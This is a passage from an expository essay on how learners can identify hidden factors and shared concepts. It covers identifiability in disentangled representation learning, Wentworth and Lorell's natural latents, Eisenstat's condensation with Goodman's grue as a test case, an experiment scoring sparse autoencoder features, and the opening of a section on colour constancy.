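This remedy uses no hidden labels, but pictures are not weighted sums of their factors. Averaging a picture of a ball on the left with one of a ball on the right gives two faint balls, not one ball in the middle. If the mixing can take any form, as it can in the theorem, the evenly spread factors again cannot be identified.

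### Change over time and several distributions

The order of the observations can help. Suppose hue and size again follow standard bell curves, but the observations are now frames of a film in which hue changes slowly and size changes quickly. The correlation between one frame and the next is 0.9 for hue and 0.1 for size, and neither factor helps to predict the other. The correlation between the rotated coordinate u in one frame and v in the next is then ½(0.1 − 0.9) = −0.4. The learner can therefore reject u and v, although they look independent within any single frame. If both factors changed at the same rate, this correlation would be zero and the learner could not use it to reject them.

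The example assumes that the mixing is a rotation. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (2024) summarises work by Hyvärinen and Morioka, who showed that patterns over time can also identify sources after more complicated mixing, given further conditions. The method needs no labels because it uses the order of the data, such as the order of frames in a film. It still assumes that the factors change independently of one another.

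A learner can also compare several distributions, as with the printer whose settings drift. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) describes how a learner can separate factors more finely as more distributions arrive. At first it can only separate the group of factors that change from those that stay the same, but with enough distributions it can identify each changing factor.

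Such methods need information about which distribution each observation came from. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) allows the hidden factors to depend on one another, but it requires an additional observed variable. Whether this variable amounts to a label depends on what it records. A clock can record the date without anyone labelling the data, but if the variable is the kind of object in the picture, someone has already sorted the objects into kinds, and the method is using those categories to find colour.

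### Pairs of pictures and interventions

Another remedy is to train the network on pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors, without labelling which ones. If two pictures differ only in hue, both u and v change, so a training method that rewards few changes per pair will favour hue and size as coordinates. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 networks on pairs that differed in one factor, and many of those trained on Shapes3D got a perfect DCI score.

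To make these pairs, the researchers held all the factors but one constant, so they had to know the factors in advance. The pairs contain no words, but they do contain the researchers' division of the pictures into hue, size and so on. If the researchers had held v constant and varied u, the same method would have found u and v. In my judgement these pairs are hidden labels. (Neighbouring frames of a video of a robot arm, which Träuble and colleagues mention as a natural source of pairs, are not, because physics decides what stays the same.)

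The same distinction applies to interventions, in which someone changes one thing and observes the result. A robot that repaints a ball can detect, without a teacher, that the hue changes and the size doesn't. But it must register that it acted, and its action must affect only one factor. A robot whose only tool inflated balls and also darkened them would have little basis for separating colour from size. If an experimenter chooses the interventions from a list of named factors, the list again acts as a hidden label.

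### Limits on how factors affect the picture

The remaining remedies restrict the mixing. One such restriction is sparsity, meaning that each factor affects only a few of the observed variables. If hue affects some pixels and size affects others, u affects both groups, so hue and size give the sparser description. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that assumptions about the mixing alone can identify independent sources, without time order or an additional variable.

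The practical gains can be small. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026), a preference for sparsity raised one network's FactorVAE score on Cars3D from 0.708 to 0.752 and its DCI score from 0.135 to 0.144. With a diffusion model, the same preference produced separate coordinates for viewing angle and colour. But colour isn't one of the official factors for Cars3D, which are the car's identity and the camera's elevation and angle. A score that rewards having all the information about the car's identity in one coordinate would therefore penalise a separate coordinate for colour.

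In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) assume that different factors change a picture in perpendicular directions. If we treat a picture as a point in a space with 12,288 axes, a small change of hue must always move it at right angles to a small change of size. They prove that this assumption, together with some technical conditions, identifies the factors even if they are correlated, provided that every combination of their values can occur.

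The last condition matters a lot, as a simple case shows. Take a row of pixels with a bright bar on a dark background, and describe the bar by its centre and width. Moving the bar to the right brightens the pixels at its right edge and darkens those at its left edge, while widening it brightens both. These changes are perpendicular because their products at the two edges cancel. But we could also describe the bar by the positions of its left and right edges. Moving one edge changes different pixels from moving the other, so these changes are perpendicular too.

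The learner can decide between the two descriptions only by checking which combinations occur. If every centre from 10 to 20 occurs with every width from 2 to 4, a left edge at 8 never occurs with a right edge at 22, so the learner should choose centre and width. If the two edges had been chosen separately when the pictures were made, the learner would choose the edges. For a ball on a field, Simon and colleagues prefer x and y coordinates to distance and angle because all combinations of x and y can occur. That is true of a rectangular field, but the preference would be reversed on a round one, where the largest x can't occur with the largest y and every distance from the centre can occur with every angle.

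None of this requires labels. The assumption is a general preference that isn't specific to colour or size, although Simon and colleagues defend it partly because it matches how people tell concepts apart. The method in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) instead looks for values of a factor at which the data suddenly become more or less common. Smooth mixing can bend the boundaries at these values but can't remove them. The method worked reasonably well on Shapes3D, even though the boundaries in that dataset are not pronounced.

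### When the factors are correlated

In the standard collections, the factors are independent by design. Träuble and colleagues used 4,260 networks to study what happens when factors are correlated. In one version of Shapes3D, they made large objects appear mostly at one end of the range of orientations and small objects at the other. In other versions, they correlated the object's colour with its size or orientation.

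They first proved that when factors are correlated, the usual methods can fit the data better by mixing the factors up. A VAE assumes that its coordinates are independent. If it gave size and orientation a coordinate each, it would generate large objects in orientations where only small ones occur, and so fit the data less well. Under the conditions of the proof, a network can match the distribution perfectly only if its representation is entangled. In the impossibility theorem, which assumes independent factors, disentangled coordinates can fit as well as any others.

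The experimental results were consistent with this. The table shows the entanglement score for the correlated pair, averaged over 180 networks at each strength of correlation. A higher score means the pair was harder to separate, and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

| | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
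| Median of the other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

In the strongly correlated cases, one coordinate typically followed the main trend, from small objects in one orientation to large ones in another, and a second coordinate recorded departures from it. This isn't obviously a mistake. Träuble and colleagues compare it to foot length and body height, which a network might combine into a single factor of size. People also have a concept of bodily size, and for many purposes it is more useful than separate concepts of foot length and height. But they can also imagine a tall person with small feet, and they would need the separate concepts if they moved to a population where the two were less correlated.

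The networks had learned more than their individual coordinates showed, because the information lay along axes slanted relative to those coordinates. One network correctly redrew pictures with combinations of size and orientation that had practically zero probability in its training data. With labels for just 100 pictures, the researchers could turn the axes and reduce the average entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 in the most strongly correlated case, and from 0.26 to 0.10 in the next most correlated case.

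Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) looked for a remedy that doesn't need labels in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*. Like Simon and colleagues, they replace independence with the weaker assumption that every combination of values is possible. Cows are usually on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. Their method penalises missing combinations. If the only pictures in a batch have the coordinates (0,0) and (1,1), then (0,1) and (1,0) are missing, and each is 1 away from the nearest picture. The penalty is the largest such distance, so it is 1 here and would be 0 if all four combinations were present.

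The next table gives the median DCI scores on Shapes3D, out of 100, for the best settings of each method.

| | No correlation | One correlated pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| β-VAE with the new penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

The penalty improved the scores in every column, but strong correlations still lowered them a lot. On pictures of a robot arm, the new method scored only 32.8 without correlations and 16.1 when one factor was correlated with all the others. Roth and colleagues also found that networks with smaller gaps tended to have higher scores. Measuring the gaps requires no labels, so it might help in choosing between networks, although gaps and scores were less closely related when the correlations were strong.

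The assumption that all combinations are possible faces a version of Carnap's companionship difficulty. If every cow in a collection of pictures stands on grass, the pictures don't show whether a cow on sand is impossible or merely rare. The learner has to decide which combinations exist outside its sample before it can separate the animal from its background.

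## Hidden variables that different observers must share

Networks trained on the same pictures often learned different coordinates, depending on their random starting points. Two people could likewise explain the same experiences by different hidden (latent) variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when such variables must correspond. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who have learned the same probability distribution over what they observe but explain it with their own latent variables. Alice wants a latent variable that is a function of Bob's, whichever one he has chosen, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

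### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose the machine by the conveyor belt takes one reading, X₁, from the left half of each object and another, X₂, from the right half. Equal numbers of objects are painted entirely green and entirely blue. Each half has a scratch with probability 1/2, independently of the colour and of the other half. Both readings give the colour, X₁ also gives whether the left half is scratched, and X₂ gives whether the right half is.

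A latent variable Λ mediates between the readings if they are independent of each other once its value is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ).

It is redundant if either reading is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. Colour is a natural latent here, because each reading shows it and the scratches have nothing else in common. A variable that recorded the colour and the left scratch would also mediate, but it wouldn't be redundant, since X₂ contains no information about the left scratch. A variable with only one possible value is always redundant, but it doesn't mediate here.

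Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk gives nearly the same temperature reading, and chunks that are far apart share almost no other information. They also mention the colour of a bicycle, which is redundant to the extent that any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle reveals it.

Their main theorem is that any mediating variable determines every redundant one. The exact case with two readings has a short proof. Let M be a mediating variable and R a redundant one, and let p be the probability that R has the value r when M has the value m. Both readings always give the same value of R, so the probability that they both give r is p. But the readings are independent given m, so this probability is also p × p. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so R has just one possible value once M is known.

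Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's variable to mediate, because his model is supposed to explain why the readings are related. If Alice's variable is natural, it is redundant, so by the theorem it is a function of Bob's. Redundancy is also necessary if this is to hold whichever mediating variable Bob uses. He could use X₁ itself, since once X₁ is known, nothing about the first reading is left to vary with the second. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

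If Alice and Bob both choose natural latents, each one's variable is a function of the other's, so the two variables differ only in the names of their values. The coordinates in the last section were not unique in this way, because rotating hue and size could give another pair that fitted equally well.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Many distributions have no natural latent. In the crate of apples and pears, let X₁ be the kind of fruit and X₂ its colour. All four combinations occur. A redundant variable can be determined from kind alone or from colour alone. It must therefore have the same value for red and green apples, which are the same kind, and for green apples and green pears, which are the same colour, and so on for all the fruit. Only a constant satisfies this, and a constant doesn't mediate between kind and colour because they are correlated. Wentworth and Lorell show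 in general that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both observations and the observations are independent given that quantity.

Such cases are rare, so they also prove an approximate version. Let H(R|M) be the average uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains for someone who knows M, and let I(X₁;X₂|M) be the information that the observations still share once M is known. Then

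H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

The first term on the right is zero if M mediates perfectly, and the other two are zero if R is perfectly redundant. Small departures from these conditions therefore loosen the bound only slightly, but the departures can be as large as the concept's entropy. In the crate example, the kind of fruit has 0.97 bits of entropy, and 0.85 bits remain once the colour is known, so the inequality guarantees almost nothing.

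Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose chance of heads, or bias, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates perfectly between them. If the first batch has 700 heads, the bias is probably within a few hundredths of 0.70, and the second batch will probably have about 700 heads too.

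Let R be whether heads or tails had the majority in the first batch. Carol can read R off the first batch. From the second batch alone, she has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R, nearly all because of coins that are almost fair. Since the first two terms of the inequality are zero, someone who knows the bias also has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R. (The simpler bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives 0.12 bits.) The actual uncertainty for someone who knows the bias is about 0.04 bits, and they would guess the majority correctly about 99% of the time.

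The majority is redundant but doesn't mediate, so it isn't a natural latent. Even when we know a coin favours heads, a batch with 900 heads still predicts about 900 in the other batch. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem*, a forum post about natural latents, suggested using the first binary digit of the bias, which shows whether the bias is above or below one half, but this doesn't mediate either. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the next table shows how much of this remains when the latent variable records the bias at different levels of precision.

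| What the variable records | Uncertainty about it after one batch | Information the batches still share |
|---|---|---|
| whether the bias is above 1/2 | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
| the bias to within a tenth | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bits |
| the bias to within a hundredth | 2.3 bits | almost none |

A finer variable mediates better but is less redundant. None of the three comes very close to meeting both conditions, even though a repeatedly flipped coin is a very simple example.

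### Allowing some randomness

Wentworth and Lorell have often used a looser, stochastic version of redundancy. Once Carol has seen one batch, she must learn nothing more about the bias from the other, even if the first batch doesn't determine it. Longer batches don't make the coin meet this condition exactly, because a second batch of the same length still doubles her data. This narrows her estimate by a factor of √2 and adds about half a bit of information about the bias, whether each batch has a thousand flips or a million.

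When there are many observations, an even weaker condition is that you can still estimate the hidden variable after removing any one of them. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die give almost the same estimate of its bias as all 1,000. But the errors in the theorem add up over the observations, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing the rolls into two sets of 500 instead.

The looser conditions also guarantee less. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* explains that Alice's variable is then only a stochastic function of Bob's, so his variable determines the probabilities of its values but not the value itself. This would matter little if a deterministic natural latent existed whenever a stochastic one did, which is easy to show when the conditions hold exactly. If the first observation, the second, and both together all lead to the same probabilities for Λ, anyone can work out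 those probabilities from either observation. The list of probabilities is therefore a redundant variable, and it also mediates between the observations.

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof for the approximate case in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In a note added to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they report that the proof had a "fatal flaw". They posted a new proof in August 2026. If the new proof is correct, it will make natural latents easier to look for in practice, because a stochastic natural latent is just a set of three variables in which any two are independent given the third.

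### Photographs of emeralds

Goodman's emeralds are a good test of whether these conditions favour green over grue. Suppose half the gems in a collection are green, half are blue, and none ever changes colour. A photographer photographs each gem on many days before and after t, in light that varies with the weather. Every photograph shows the gem's colour, and photographs of the same gem have nothing else in common. Colour is therefore a natural latent across the photographs.

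In the simplified version of grue, a thing is grue on a given day if it is green before t or blue afterwards. A green gem is grue in photographs taken before t and bleen in later ones, so "grue" doesn't name a property that stays the same across all its photographs. If the photographs have no dates, a person looking at one can't even tell whether the gem was grue at the time.

If each photograph has a date stamp, a grue speaker can use one rule for early photographs and another for late ones, because the functions f₁ and f₂ in the definition of redundancy don't have to be the same. The first group then contains the gems that are grue in an early photograph or bleen in a late one, which are the green gems. The grue speaker therefore finds the same latent variable as everyone else, but with a longer definition. This supports Norton's view that complete redescriptions in terms of grue leave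 nothing to disagree about.

Goodman's own grue gives a less reassuring result. It depends on whether anyone examined the gem before t, so whether a gem is grue never changes. Suppose the photographer took all the pictures of some gems before t, and nobody saw the other gems until afterwards. Half the gems of each colour are in each group. An undated photograph of a green gem then gives no information about whether the gem is grue. If the photographs are date-stamped, any one of them shows whether the gem is grue, so grue is exactly as redundant as green.

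Neither colour nor grue is now a natural latent, because photographs of the same gem also agree about whether they come from before or after t. The natural latent is a variable with four values: green and early, green and late, blue and early, and blue and late. Alice might describe these values by colour and period, and Bob by grue and period. The theorem guarantees only that their variables are the same up to renaming, so it determines the four groups of gems but gives no reason to sort them by colour rather than grue. Garrabrant's factored sets, which need no given variables, could separate colour from grue if the four values all had different probabilities, but in this collection the probabilities are equal.

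None of this shows whether emeralds will be green in 2051, because Alice and Bob start out agreeing on the distribution of all the photographs, including the later ones.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that holds everything two or more observations share. But things often share information at several levels. All dogs share some features, all poodles share more, and photographs of one poodle share still more. Sam Eisenstat's paper *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) deals with many latent variables at once. Abram Demski introduced the paper to readers of the forum LessWrong in *Condensation* (November 2025).

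Demski explains the idea with an information desk, where visitors ask one or more questions from a known list and clerks find the answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor has asked all their questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag, and the less text there is in total, the better. A notebook on differential equations might have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Copying the equations into the notebooks on each subject would mean fetching them twice whenever a visitor asked about both.

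Ordinary compression gives no reason to organise the notebooks this way, because it only rewards making the whole library short. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates the difference with 36 points that form four clusters, which form two groups. A program that predicts each point from all the earlier ones describes the complete set as briefly as possible, but it has to retrieve the other 35 points to answer a question about only the last one. A model with separate variables for the group centres and cluster centres needs to retrieve only a few variables.

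In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables X₁, X₂ and so on, and the notebooks are latent variables. Y_A is the latent variable that contributes to all the given variables in a set A and to no others. Anyone who knows all the latent variables that contribute to a given variable must be able to reconstruct it exactly. The conditioned score for a set of questions Q is

the sum of H(Y_A | every Y_B whose set B includes all of A and more), over all A that overlap Q.

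The brackets contain conditions because a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics always fetches the one on differential equations too, so the first notebook can rely on the second. No score can be lower than the entropy of the answers. If the score equals this minimum for every Q, the latent variables are a perfect condensation.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three more coins then choose one word each, "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. A single word contains two bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice within it, and the three words together contain four. The table compares three ways of storing the words.

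| Words asked about | Minimum | Each word stored separately | Topic stored once, for all three words | Topic stored once, for words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

In the last column, the tags for word 1 omit the topic, so that word has to be stored in full, and a question about words 1 and 2 retrieves the topic twice. Only the arrangement with the topic under all three words is perfect. So the score depends both on finding the right concept and on recording which observations it is about.

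### When condensations agree

Gillen and Chiang report the conditions under which a condensation is perfect. Each latent variable must be a function of any one of the given variables it contributes to, as the topic is a function of any single word. Each latent variable's parents must also be the latent variables that contribute to everything it contributes to and more. Given its parents, each latent variable must be independent of all the others except its descendants.

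According to the agreement theorem, any two perfect condensations of the same given variables contain the same concepts, if a concept is defined as the latent variable for some set A plus the latent variables for all larger sets that include A. Together, these variables in Alice's model determine the corresponding variables in Bob's, and vice versa.

The word example shows why the theorem is about bundles. Alice might record the first word by its topic and whether it is "cat" or "hammer" rather than "dog" or "saw". Bob could use the topic and whether the word is "cat" or "saw". Both condensations are perfect, but Alice's second variable gives no information about Bob's unless the topic is also known. "Cat or saw" is related to "cat or hammer" as bleen is to blue. The theorem identifies the topic, which every word shares, but leaves the concepts below it open to Goodman's kind of redescription.

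For scores that aren't perfect, Eisenstat proved a more general theorem that bounds how much uncertainty one model leaves about a concept in the other. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) discusses when the bound is small enough to be interesting. In one favourable case, there are many biased dice and many observations, and each observation is the sum of a roll of two dice. No single observation determines a die's bias, but a large enough set of observations involving that die nearly does. If no two dice contribute to almost the same observations, the latent variables in any two good models should pair off one to one. Otherwise, each variable in one model should at least be a function of a few variables in the other. Eisenstat does not spell out proofs of these results, and he calls the example somewhat artificial.

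### Converting one theory into the other

A natural latent can always be turned into a condensation. Gillen and Chiang put it at the top, as the variable that contributes to everything, and put each observation in a variable of its own at the bottom. For the two readings of the painted objects, a question about both then costs

H(Λ) + H(X₁|Λ) + H(X₂|Λ) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits,

which is the joint entropy of one colour and two scratches. Mediation makes the last two terms add up to the entropy of both readings given the colour, and redundancy ensures that storing the colour separately adds nothing the readings don't contain. If the original conditions hold only to within a small error, the error in the score is at most twice as large.

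To go the other way, they choose some of the observations and bundle together all the latent variables that contribute to more than one of them. The bundle mediates between the chosen observations, but it is usually only a weak natural latent, meaning that it can be recovered from all but one of them. It is a full natural latent if the observations share nearly all their common information at the top level, as the three words do. The agreement theorem for natural latents is then the special case of the condensation theorem with only one shared variable.

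Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, and originally wanted to describe what different minds have in common without assuming that one way of representing the world is correct. Demski thinks Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since it also specifies conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables. Gillen and Chiang suggest that "inter-subjective" would be more exact than "objective", because the agreement depends on the observers having similar observations.

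### Where the given variables come from

Both theories start with observations already divided into variables. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to break up what they see. Demski writes that dividing observations into variables "is already putting a conceptual frame on them", which is why Eisenstat speaks of given variables rather than observable ones.

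Regrouping the same readings from the painted objects can remove colour as a shared hidden variable. If one variable is the colour and the other consists of the two scratches, the variables are independent, so the only natural latent is a constant.

The given variables can even be chosen so that bleen, rather than colour, is the natural latent. An object is bleen if it is blue with no scratch on its left half, or green with one. Half the objects are bleen, whichever scratches they have. Suppose the first variable records whether the object is bleen and whether it has a left scratch, and the second records whether it is bleen and whether it has a right scratch. Together, these contain the same information as the original readings, but colour is no longer redundant because it can't be determined from the second variable alone.

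One reply is that no sensible sensor works like this. A camera records what is at different places, and a film records what happens at different times. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture their observations as separated in space or time, although the theorem doesn't require it. On this view, physics determines the given variables, and the left and right halves of an object are better candidates than a contrived mixture of colour and scratches. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, adds that observers need to share only a few variables, such as the readings of some scientific instruments, and may then find that they also share many abstract concepts.

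This is a good reply for observers who already know what is near to what, but it doesn't help the learner in Davis's story, who at first can't tell where one pixel ends and the next begins. Even for ordinary observers, places and times leave open many choices of given variables. In a photograph, the whole image could be one variable, or each patch or pixel could be.

The size of the given variables matters in condensation too. Besides the version with probabilities, there is one in which the clerks' notebooks contain strings of 0s and 1s. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that a clerk who has to record a single flip needs a whole digit, even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time. Storing the coin's bias can therefore save space only if each given variable is a run of several flips. Demski considers this a blemish, and suggests letting some symbols count as shorter than others,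 so that a very likely outcome would need less than a full digit.

Demski prefers to think of given variables as questions of interest. This makes the assumption more natural, since people do approach the world with questions. It also brings the theory closer to Davis's view that concepts depend on what people want to predict.

### Information that no part contains

A different problem arises when variables jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the results of two fair coin flips, and X₃ records whether they match. Each variable has one bit of entropy and any two are independent, but all three together have only two bits because any two determine the third. In a perfect condensation, a latent variable that contributes to two or more of them must be a function of each of those. But two independent variables can't both determine the same latent unless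 it is constant. The three variables must therefore be stored separately, which takes three bits even though they jointly contain only two. So no perfect condensation exists, and there is no natural latent in the full sense either. Demski attributes the general failure to interaction information, which can be negative. In this example, learning X₃ increases the information that X₁ and X₂ share from zero to one bit, whereas in the simpler cases learning a third variable reduces the information the other two share.

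Many everyday concepts seem to be somewhat like this. A carbon atom in a dog is just like one in a cat, and the animal is a dog because of how its atoms are arranged. Similarly, *Condensation and Relevance* gives the example of a photograph's subject, which one can find only by taking in the whole image.

Larger pieces solve part of the problem. Every cell with a nucleus contains the animal's DNA, so the species is redundant across cells but not across atoms. However, no single cell shows whether a dog is sitting or standing. For posture, we can use the weaker condition, which requires only that the remaining pieces determine the variable when any one piece is removed. For example, a photograph of a sitting dog still shows that the dog is sitting if one pixel is missing.

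The weaker condition is sometimes too easy to meet. In the coin example, any two of the three variables determine everything, so the complete record of both coins is a weak natural latent, but a useless one because it simply copies the data. In the photograph example, the latent variable would contain everything that many pixels share, including the lighting, the lawn and the colour of the dog's coat, and "dog" would be only one of many functions of this variable.

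Condensation could in principle separate these, because they affect different sets of pixels. Eisenstat illustrates the difficulty with a picture of a tree. One latent variable could give the rough position and shape of the tree, and smaller ones could give the details of its branches. If the branches are much smaller than the tree, a person can infer the tree's shape without looking at any particular branch. But if a branch makes up a large part of the tree, information about the branch is also information about the tree, and the proposed conditions no longer separate the two. He expects many natural distributions, such as the colours at different points of a scene, will not satisfy his current conditions.

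He hopes for weaker kinds of agreement in such cases. For example, a walker might toss a coin at each step to decide whether to move left or right. One observer might summarise the path by the walker's position halfway through, then at the quarter points, and so on. Another might choose different times. A few positions from one summary give a good estimate of each position in the other, even though the variables don't match one to one. Human languages may be related in this looser way more often than by exact translation.

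### Whether minds use these variables

The theorems describe what Alice can guarantee if she chooses a natural latent, but they don't imply that she or anyone else has chosen one. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that minds will. A mind that has to predict some observations from others, and can pass along only limited information, should favour the mediating variable that contains the least information. This is the natural latent, because every other mediator contains it. A mind that needs to reason reliably when any one observation might fail should favour variables it can recover from each of several observations, and the natural latent contains the most information of these.

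These reasons apply to the extent that minds face such pressures. People also have reasons to remember details that only one observation reveals, such as a scar that identifies their own dog, and to ignore shared information that makes no difference to them.

As evidence that concepts converge, Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. They add that researchers can find recognisable concepts in neural networks, and that separately trained networks seem to develop similar representations. The argument about babies is persuasive but limited, because an innate sense of similarity like the one Quine proposed would also explain why babies need few examples, even if their concepts were not natural latents.

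Demski doubts that condensation is a good model of thought as it stands. It ignores how much computation the clerks need to carry out the instructions in a notebook. The rule that visitors ask several questions at once is also hard to justify except by its results. Without it, a clerk could keep a separate notebook with the answer to each question and would have no reason to store common information together. Demski suggests penalising storage as well as retrieval, because copying the same information into many notebooks would then be penalised even if visitors asked one question at a time.

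### A first experimental test

Eisenstat's paper gives no procedure for finding good latent variables. Kirchner tested whether the score could at least compare candidates, and knew of nobody who had computed it before. The candidates came from the internal activity of language models. Some came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Others came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each direction into a yes-or-no variable and assigned it to the word positions it correlated with. The score then measured how many bits the variables saved compared with storing every word separately.

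In the first test, Kirchner made artificial data from seven hidden yes-or-no properties, each "yes" 15% of the time. One affected all eight positions in a sequence, two affected four each, and four affected two each. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible saving, and the other methods did much worse. The autoencoder also scored best when its variables were set to be "yes" 15% of the time, a figure Kirchner hadn't supplied.

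The ranking was the same, with smaller gaps, for 50,000 openings of children's stories. The autoencoder's best variable picked out "once upon a time there was a", which carries information about all eight words. PCA's best variable only indicated whether the last word was a function word such as "the" or "of".

In the third test, PCA beat the autoencoder, reversing the earlier ranking. The language model GPT-2 small read five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and had to predict the second. The shared information was which of 50 possible words came first, which amounts to about 5.6 bits. Each of the autoencoder's four variables picked out a single word, such as whether the first word was "gym". Each was "yes" about 2% of the time, so together they could convey only about 0.6 bits. PCA's variables were each "yes" for about a fifth of the words, and four of those can convey up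 to 2.9 bits. When Kirchner reduced the number of possible words to eight, PCA's lead shrank in proportion.

Kirchner concludes that the score measures how well a method's inductive bias suits the data. Sparse autoencoders do well when the shared concepts are rare yes-or-no properties, and badly when the concepts are choices among many options. The result is useful for comparing methods, but the exact savings depended on about a dozen decisions in the procedure.

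The choice of given variables also mattered, much as one would expect from the objection. On random twelve-word passages from the open web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner doesn't conclude that ordinary text lacks shared concepts. The given variables were positions in the passage, and the seventh word of one passage has no particular connection with the seventh word of another. Noun phrases or clauses might have worked better, but someone would first have to divide the text into them.

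None of these tests addressed the agreement theorem itself. Kirchner suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether those that score well find the same concepts and assign them to the same words.

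## Human colour dimensions and colour names from the statistics of light

In the last section's example, every photograph of a gem showed its colour, whatever the weather. Real cameras and eyes receive light reflected from surfaces, so each reading depends on both the surface and the light falling on it. People nevertheless see a lemon as yellow at noon and at dusk, an ability called colour constancy. They also sort colours into a few named categories, and speakers of unrelated languages often draw the boundaries in similar places. The statistics of natural scenes, the receptors in the eye and the needs of speakers could each explain part of this.

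### Separating the light from the surface

A sensor reading of 20 could come from a surface that reflects 20% of a light of strength 100, or from one that reflects 50% of a light of strength 40. Readings at three wavelengths are still ambiguous. A white sheet that reflects 90% of the light at long, medium and short wavelengths gives readings of 90, 54 and 36 in reddish evening light with strengths of 100, 60 and 40. A reddish sheet that reflects 90%, 54% and 36% gives the same readings in white light with a strength of 100 at all three wavelengths.

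Maloney and Wandell (1986), in *Color constancy*, worked out what a learner has to assume to tell such cases apart. They write the reading of a sensor of type k as

p_k = ∫ E(λ) S(λ) R_k(λ) dλ,

where E(λ) is the strength of the light at wavelength λ, S(λ) is the proportion the surface reflects, and R_k(λ) is the sensitivity of the sensor. The learner knows the sensitivities and the readings, and wants S.

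Maloney and Wandell assume that lights and surfaces vary in only a few ways. Each reflectance curve is a weighted sum of n fixed curves that the learner knows in advance, and each light is a weighted sum of m other such curves. With three types of sensor and n = m = 3, ten surfaces under one light give 30 readings, but there are 33 unknown weights, 30 for the surfaces and three for the light. Adding surfaces doesn't help, because each one adds as many unknowns as readings. If n = 2 and m is still 3, the 30 readings have to determine only 23 unknowns.

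Suppose, for example, the learner knows that every surface's reflectance at medium wavelengths is the average of its reflectances at long and short wavelengths. Under an unknown light, two surfaces give long, medium and short readings of (60, 32, 8) and (20, 40, 32). The light can't be white, because 32 isn't the average of 60 and 8. Both surfaces obey the rule only if the strengths of the light are in the ratio 100:80:40. If those are the actual strengths, the first surface reflects 60%, 40% and 20%, and the second reflects 20%, 50% and 80%. The overall strength remains unknown, since a light twice as strong falling on surfaces half as reflective would give the same readings.

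Real lights and surfaces come fairly close to the assumption. Maloney and Wandell cite an analysis of 150 chips from the Munsell collection, a standard set of painted colour samples, in which three curves captured 99.2% of the variation in reflectance. The same three curves also approximated 337 natural surfaces well, and three or four curves were enough to approximate 622 measurements of daylight. But people have only three types of receptor for daylight vision, so this method could recover surfaces exactly only if they varied in at most two ways. It also requires at least two different surfaces and a light that is roughly the same across a region. Maloney and Wandell conclude that a visual system like ours can only approximate colour constancy.

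The method doesn't require colour names, but it does require the fixed curves, which scientists found by measuring surfaces under lamps whose light they knew. A learner that had only the mixed readings would have to obtain the curves some other way.

### The main directions of variation

The three types of receptor are called cones, and they respond most strongly to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Some cells further along the visual pathway compare the L and M signals, and others compare the S signal with L and M together. These are the opponent channels, traditionally called red–green and blue–yellow.

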